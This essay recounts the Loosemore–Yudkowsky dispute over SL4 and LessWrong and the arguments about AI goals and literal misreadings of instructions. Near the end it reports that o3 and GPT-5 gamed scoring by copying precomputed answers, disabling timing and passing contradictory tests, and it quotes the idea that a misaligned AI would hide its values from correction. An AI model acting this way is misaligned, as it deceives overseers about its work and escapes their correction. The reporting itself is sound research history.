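In his harsh reply of 25 August, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not say Loosemore was "bluffing", because someone who does not know that a field exists cannot know that he is ignorant of it.

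On the evening of 26 August, a little over a day later, Loosemore posted his "Collected Writings". He sent Part 2, on complex systems, at 20:35 by the archive's clock, and Part 9 less than four minutes later. Part 9 repeated his argument of 3 May under a new title, "What Happens When Humans are Not Perfectly Rational?". He left in the remark that perhaps somebody had already done the experiment, although Yudkowsky had told him that many people had. He could easily have acknowledged that reply in a sentence, even though a collection of old writings need not answer new criticism, and the omission must have looked to Yudkowsky like a refusal to listen.

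By his own later account, Loosemore offered at about this time to put the dispute to an outside expert. Anyone on the list could propose the expert, and he would accept the expert's opinion. Yudkowsky then announced that Loosemore was banned, and soon afterwards told the list to stop discussing the affair. Loosemore recalled this order once as a ban on discussing the topic and once as a ban on discussing him.

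The announcement is message 15895 in the list's archive for August 2006. Loosemore could still post at 20:38 on the 26th, so the ban almost certainly took effect between that evening and the end of the month. Everyone who later described it agreed that the decision was made by Yudkowsky, who ran the list and was also the other party to the argument.

Yudkowsky gave dishonesty as his reason for the removal. In 2012, when the matter came up on LessWrong, he wrote that Loosemore had lied about his credentials by claiming to be, in Yudkowsky's words, "an experienced cognitive scientist who knew all about the conjunction fallacy". Luke Muehlhauser, who by then directed the Singularity Institute, also pointed to message 15895 and said that Loosemore had been banned for dishonesty. Loosemore replied that he had not been dishonest and that Yudkowsky had taken several of his remarks out of context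 to make him appear to say things he had not said.

Yudkowsky's sentence makes two separate charges. Loosemore plainly knew less about the conjunction fallacy than someone correcting others about it should. But that does not show he was not a cognitive scientist, because the field is wide, and someone can work for years on language or neural networks without studying biases. One commenter said in 2012 that people forget familiar experiments in the heat of an argument, and that a man inventing a career would hardly volunteer, as Loosemore had, that he did not teach graduate students. The messages of May and August support a charge of overconfidence but not of lying, and on 25 August Yudkowsky himself had preferred a more innocent explanation.

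### What set it off

Loosemore explained the ban by saying that Yudkowsky needed to stop him after he proposed an outside judge. The ban did follow that proposal, but it also followed the "Collected Writings" and months of mutual irritation, so the timing alone cannot establish which of them caused it. The motive is also doubtful, because Yudkowsky had little to fear from a judge on the main question. An honest expert would have opened the 1983 paper, found the "whether or not" experiment and told Loosemore that his reading accounted for only part of the result. The same expert might, however, have embarrassed Yudkowsky over Mellers.

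Some readers in 2012 thought the offer itself was obnoxious because they believed facts and logic should settle a scientific argument. That seems unfair to Loosemore. Kahneman and Hertwig had accepted an arbiter in a dispute over the same problem five years before, and nobody thought less of them for it. An expert could at least have told the list what researchers had already tested, which was most of what the two men were disputing.

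People who had read SL4 at the time disagreed about the ban. One thought Yudkowsky was basically right in the argument but called the punishment more than a little disproportionate. He compared Loosemore with John Clark, another member, who he thought had wilfully misunderstood arguments about Gödel for years without being thrown out. Yudkowsky replied that Clark had never lied about his credentials. A member who was 16 in 2006 thought Loosemore was a crank on the subject and found it very hard to believe that Yudkowsky would tell flagrant lies, though he admitted that he had not followed every technical detail. Another, who had seen many of the emails, said that Loosemore disagreed often and undiplomatically, and that Yudkowsky labelled him a stupid troll when he should have addressed Loosemore's arguments.

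People who came to the archive later also disagreed. A newcomer could not see why anyone would call Yudkowsky's announcement a slanderous tirade. Another reader, who read as much of the debate as he could find, decided that Loosemore mostly knew what he was talking about but was either somewhat dishonest or extremely imprecise. A third thought that both men had behaved badly, and that no honourable person would use a moderator's power against his own main opponent. This criticism holds even if every accusation against Loosemore was true, because Yudkowsky could have asked another member to decide or stopped replying.

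The member who had seen the emails also remembered that traffic on SL4 fell for months afterwards. He thought this was probably because most participants were disgusted. Another commenter pointed out that people often drift away from a list after any loud quarrel, whoever was in the right. Goertzel started a new list, and many of SL4's members moved to it.

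## How the dispute continued on AGI lists, on LessWrong and in later criticism

Goertzel already ran a list about AGI when Loosemore was banned from SL4. Yudkowsky (2006) had copied his side of another argument to it in *Two draft papers*, a message to Bill Hibbard sent on 12 June, more than ten weeks before the ban. The "new" list that a former member remembered was therefore probably Goertzel's other one, which was closest in subject to SL4. It was about the Singularity, the expected moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. But Goertzel later dated both lists to 2004, so the former member, apparently the Phil Goetz who had posted on SL4 in 2005, may have been right about where people went but wrong about the list's age.

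### Constraints instead of commands

Loosemore kept arguing about motivation on the AGI list. Around 2008 he debated the work of Steve Omohundro, who had argued that almost any goal-driven AI would try to improve itself, protect its goals and gather resources. Loosemore thought Omohundro was assuming, without saying so, a "goal stack", in which the machine stores its goals as explicit statements and breaks each one into smaller goals. He granted that this works for an order such as putting a red pyramid on a green block, but argued that an order like "Improve Thyself" has countless readings, so nobody can deduce from it what the machine will do. He preferred a diffuse system of many urges and constraints, in which self-improvement is only a tendency, as it is in most people.

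He used himself as an example, saying that he was heterosexual and had no wish to be otherwise, yet could imagine rewiring his own desires as an experiment, knowing that his later self would be quite happy. He said he had used this argument when he first arrived on SL4, and wondered whether it was why some members took an instant dislike to him.

Mark Waser, another member of the AGI list, replied that any such system has an equivalent utility function, the weighted sum of its urges and constraints. If curiosity has a weight of five and the wish to stay the same a weight of two, a goal-driven machine will try the experiment too. Waser was right that the example doesn't distinguish between the two designs. But an equivalent function may be far too complicated to write down, and Loosemore was asking which design people could build and trust.

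Loosemore (2011), in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, explained on the Extropians' list why he trusted his own design for such a system. He pictured thought as many simple agents that adjust to their neighbours until the whole settles into a stable pattern. A motivational system made the same way, he argued, would hold its values in place with a very large number of mutually reinforcing constraints. An AI that began with empathy for human beings could not drift into a bizarre new motive, because that would break too many constraints at once. It would also keep any redesign of itself consistent with that empathy. Loosemore thought a cosmic ray was no more likely to give it violent motives than to give a person a working third arm. Human beings are dangerous, he said, because evolution also gave them selfish and aggressive modules, which a designer could leave out.

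This kind of redundancy protects against random damage. If a thousand constraints each have a small, independent chance of failing, most of them will almost certainly survive. But redundancy doesn't protect against a mistake that all the constraints share. If the designers misunderstood empathy and trained the whole swarm on their misunderstanding, the constraints would preserve the mistake as strongly as they would have preserved real empathy. Small errors might also accumulate. Michael Wilson, who had criticised Loosemore in 2005, warned on one of Goertzel's lists that any real uncertainty about an AI's friendliness compounds each time the AI modifies itself. If its values have a 99 per cent chance of surviving each redesign, they have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred.

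Loosemore's complex-systems argument also met resistance on the AGI list. He had named four features that he thought made an intelligent system impossible to design in the ordinary way. One member replied that Google's vast computing network had all four and still worked more or less as its engineers intended. Ed Porter, who argued with him there in July 2008, complained of "pompous BS" but admitted that Loosemore occasionally said something quite thoughtful.

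### The ban as evidence, 2012

According to Loosemore, supporters of the Singularity Institute kept interrupting his discussions of AGI to tell everyone that Yudkowsky had banned him. The best-documented case began on Facebook on 7 April 2012. Loosemore had gone to LessWrong to explain that Yudkowsky had misunderstood an argument about consciousness by the philosopher David Chalmers. He complained on Facebook that all his contributions were "relegated to the trash" less than a day after Yudkowsky took an interest in the thread. He added that Chalmers had then appeared and agreed that Yudkowsky had misunderstood.

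Muehlhauser replied that nobody had removed anything. Readers had voted the comments down, and LessWrong by default collapsed any comment with a score below −3, which a reader could still open with a click. This was a good answer, but he should not have gone on to call Loosemore's complaint "misleading to the point of being dishonest" and compare it with the messages that had led to the SL4 ban. Loosemore reasonably objected that an accusation from 2006 had no bearing on whether votes can amount to censorship. He compared the downvoting to members of Congress shouting down a colleague, though readers could still choose to read the collapsed comments.

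In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. Loosemore commented that it did not go far enough. He wrote that the Institute was obsessed with utility functions, which might be too unstable ever to produce human-level intelligence. He also called it a "cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed", and cited his treatment on SL4 and afterwards as evidence.

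Muehlhauser answered that he had long disagreed deeply with Yudkowsky about matters fundamental to the Institute, and that Yudkowsky had nevertheless suggested him as its director and continued to support him. Other readers pointed to Karnofsky's critique, which was far more damaging than anything Loosemore had written and had received a great many upvotes. Loosemore said it got them because the Institute wanted money that Karnofsky controlled. One reader replied that there was no reason to think the Institute's staff had cast even a tenth of the votes.

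Replies to Loosemore were mixed. One reader noticed that some of his early comments had scored well and then fallen, as if somebody had voted them down regardless of content. Another described a softer form of censorship, in which members with high scores had more power to vote comments down. A third thought LessWrong shared some properties with a successful cult but was "hilariously self-defeating" in other ways. A reader who had first upvoted Loosemore changed his vote after seeing the discussion, and decided that people kept mentioning the ban because Loosemore's current behaviour fitted the same pattern. Loosemore did not help his case by naming one opponent "Idiot of the Week" and saying that he visited the site only for entertainment.

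The ban is poor evidence of a cult. It shows that Yudkowsky once used his power badly against an opponent, but a cult would hardly have let its members debate it at length, with several taking Loosemore's side.

### Bensinger's essay and the "permanent idiot"

The argument about machines resumed in 2013. Loosemore had written that an AI that couldn't tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too stupid to threaten anyone, because it would also be confused about which end of a weapon to point at its enemy.

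Rob Bensinger replied in an essay on LessWrong that the AI may understand perfectly well what people meant and still have no motive to act on it. He argued that programmers have to write the seed AI before any superintelligence exists to advise them. They cannot tell the seed to follow the true meaning of their words, because it may not yet understand that instruction. Nor can they tell it to become friendly once it is clever enough, unless they can already specify what it should turn into. Bensinger wrote that if they could make an AI care reliably about their real intentions, they would already have solved the problem of Friendly AI.

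He also thought partial success had different effects in the two tasks. An AI slightly better than a person at improving AI can use that advantage to become better still, but an AI whose values are half right has no similar reason to make them fully right, and its edits may make them better or worse.

In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky warned readers in a comment that Loosemore was "a known permanent idiot". The reply addressed the comment's author as the creator of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel, and later participants also attributed the remark to him. Loosemore asked whether Yudkowsky would like to discuss it with him or with his attorney.

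Goetz defended Loosemore as a professor of mathematics with about twenty refereed publications on AI. He recalled a conference, probably in 2009, where Selmer Bringsjord argued that safe AI needed goals written in formal logic, and Loosemore explained from the audience, undiplomatically, why that was hopeless. Goetz counted only himself and Loosemore as critics of Yudkowsky's plans who had decades of experience turning English statements into formal representations and running them in AI systems, and Yudkowsky had dismissed both. Goetz thought this was a warning sign in a man who controlled his own forum and could rely on its votes.

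Yudkowsky repeated his charge about the SL4 credentials, looked through Loosemore's papers, and asked, "Where is his theorem?", though Loosemore was a cognitive scientist. Another commenter checked more carefully and found no listing for Loosemore in the main database of mathematical research and far fewer than twenty papers on AI, but still considered him an expert in the subject. In 2012, Loosemore had described his post as being on the mathematics and physical science faculty of Wells College in New York State. On another LessWrong thread, he replied to a one-word "No" by listing two of his papers, and added that nobody could expect a "voice of sanity" to be heard there.

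### The nanny and the smiley faces

Loosemore gave his fullest answer in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, which he delivered at an AI workshop. LessWrong readers were debating it by May 2015. In it he discussed a scenario from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had suggested in 2012 that a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore called this machine the Maverick Nanny. He wrote that most people would think such a plan a sign of insanity if a person proposed it, and asked why anyone should call the same plan superintelligent when it came from a machine.

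Loosemore drew support from an earlier argument between Yudkowsky and Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to value smiling human faces and then covers the galaxy with tiny smiley-face pictures. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky had already answered this in his message of June 2006. He said that an AI could tell two things apart without classifying them as people would like. Programmers might show an AI fifteen pictures, three of human smiles marked "good" and twelve of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "bad". The rules "a smiling person is good" and "anything smile-shaped is good" both fit all fifteen. They disagree only when the AI meets a drawn smiley face, which was not among the examples. A more intelligent machine will distinguish the drawing from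 a person more clearly, but nothing in the new picture shows which rule the programmers wanted. By then Hibbard had given up fixed recognition of happiness and wanted the AI to keep learning it from human agreement. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, with tiny loudspeakers chirping approval instead of tiny faces.

Loosemore proposed adding "checking code" to make the AI consult its programmers whenever its plan might conflict with what they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might do so best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI would not check with them first. He accused Yudkowsky of designing the machine to fail by letting efficiency override everything else.

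The two sides were describing different machines. If satisfaction is a score, and honest service earns 90 points while rewiring earns 100, the AI will choose rewiring even without a separate goal of efficiency. If consultation is a condition every plan must meet, the rewiring plan fails it. Loosemore's version is clearly safer, and he was right that a designer could choose it. But the designer still has to define consent so that the AI cannot get it by deception or careful persuasion, which is harder than Loosemore's word "trivial" suggested.

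### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore attributed all these nightmare scenarios to one type of design, which he named Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as explicit statements, reasons from them by rule and maximizes expected utility. He contrasted it with "swarm relaxation", the system of weak constraints he had described in 2011. He observed that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical type, while about seven billion of the other type, humans, already existed. This was a fair warning against calling any AI behaviour inevitable, but it did not show that the other type was safe, because those humans include tyrants and murderers, and he had himself admitted that people are not safe.

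Loosemore argued that people who feared logical AIs assumed such a machine would obey a Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, acting on its conclusions whatever the evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. Yet a superintelligence would know that its concepts were imprecise, that its probabilities contained errors and that it often had to cut its searches short. It would therefore know that it was fallible while behaving as if it were not. Loosemore thought such a large contradiction would cripple the machine long before it became dangerous. If it ignored obvious evidence about the dopamine drip, it had probably been ignoring obvious evidence throughout its development. He thought it more likely that the machine would notice the fault and ask its makers to rebuild it as a swarm.

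The main reply on LessWrong, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, flatly denied that the doctrine is taken seriously. Yudkowsky's imagined AI changes its beliefs in response to the protests, learning that people hate the drip and that its programmers regret the goal they gave it. It still acts the same way, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers want. Atkins had made much the same argument about the paperclip-maker in 2005.

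Loosemore replied that sticking to a literal goal in the face of such evidence was what he meant by the doctrine, and that Omohundro had accepted this when they talked at the workshop. A reader then noticed that Loosemore had given the doctrine two meanings. In the essay, the machine cannot consider that its reasoning may have failed, while in the comments it knows the plan is dreadful and carries it out anyway. Loosemore chose the second and said the difference hardly mattered.

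Loosemore's contradiction depends on the first meaning, infallibility about facts. "I may be wrong about the facts" contradicts "I cannot be wrong about the facts", but not "I want something my makers regret". A burglar can know that the owner of a house objects, and even doubt his own judgment about the alarm, without contradicting himself. One commenter suggested "value infallibility" as a better name for what Loosemore had in mind, and under that name the paradox disappears.

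Loosemore's best point, the one about childhood, survives this objection. A machine that wildly misread every instruction would never get past early development in the laboratory. But one with slightly wrong values could behave well for years, because in ordinary cases those values would lead to the same actions as the right ones. A commenter on Bensinger's essay added that such an AI would also have a reason to hide the difference while its makers could still correct it.

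When pressed for an alternative, Loosemore said he would write the AI's highest goal as a long, vague and generous statement that included a warning against extremes. He thought it would be better still to give no goal special status and rely on a mass of contextual constraints. That would remove the single point of failure he feared, though someone would still have to get the constraints right.

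### Models that know and do it anyway

For years neither side could point to a machine that understood its instructions well and broke them. In June 2025 METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, described some. One task scored OpenAI's model o3 on how fast its program ran. The model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it as its own, and disabled a step needed to time the work. o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, but in below 1 per cent on a broader set of software tasks, where it usually could not see how METR would score it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference.

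These results are hard to reconcile with Loosemore's claim that a machine able to see such a conflict and ignore it would be too incoherent to be capable. o3 was very capable by the standards of 2025. It was also a large neural network, much closer to his swarm than to a logical AI, yet its many small interacting parts did not make it reliably faithful to what people meant.

The evidence does not fully support Yudkowsky's side, however. The cheating probably came from training that rewarded high scores however the model got them, rather than from an explicit goal that somebody had typed in. The wording of instructions could also matter more than METR found. In October 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so that a model can pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 cheated on 76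 per cent of one group of tasks, but stricter instructions almost eliminated the cheating on another group. Such instructions would have less effect on a machine that pursued one fixed goal and was indifferent to what people wanted.

### Shooting the messenger

The dispute came up again some years later in a LessWrong thread about Cox's theorem, which shows that, under certain assumptions, any reasonable way of measuring degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. The mathematician Joseph Halpern had found a counterexample to the original version, and a member called Haziq asked what this meant for LessWrong's faith in Bayesian reasoning. Another member, TAG, predicted that the community would attack anyone who refuted its central ideas. TAG gave Loosemore as an example, citing the "permanent idiot" remark rather than the ban.

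TAG thought Loosemore's real point was that an AI would not understand words one way when obeying orders and another way when dealing with the world. TAG's opponent answered that the fears about AI never depended on such a split. He also argued that those fears would be reasonable even if 99 per cent of workable designs were safe, since the remaining one per cent could cause disaster. When TAG appealed to Loosemore's practical experience, his opponent replied that neither Loosemore nor Yudkowsky had built an intelligent machine.

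Haziq's opponent had better evidence on the charge itself. LessWrong's readers had heavily downvoted Yudkowsky's insult and kept talking to Loosemore. Kaj Sotala, a prominent member, later wrote a post crediting Loosemore's essay with an important point, and the post reached a score of 23. TAG had shown that Yudkowsky could be very rude to a critic, which nobody disputed. Haziq still decided to delete his account and blamed the community's habit of shooting messengers, although the only sign of hostility his opponent could find was a couple of downvotes on one question.
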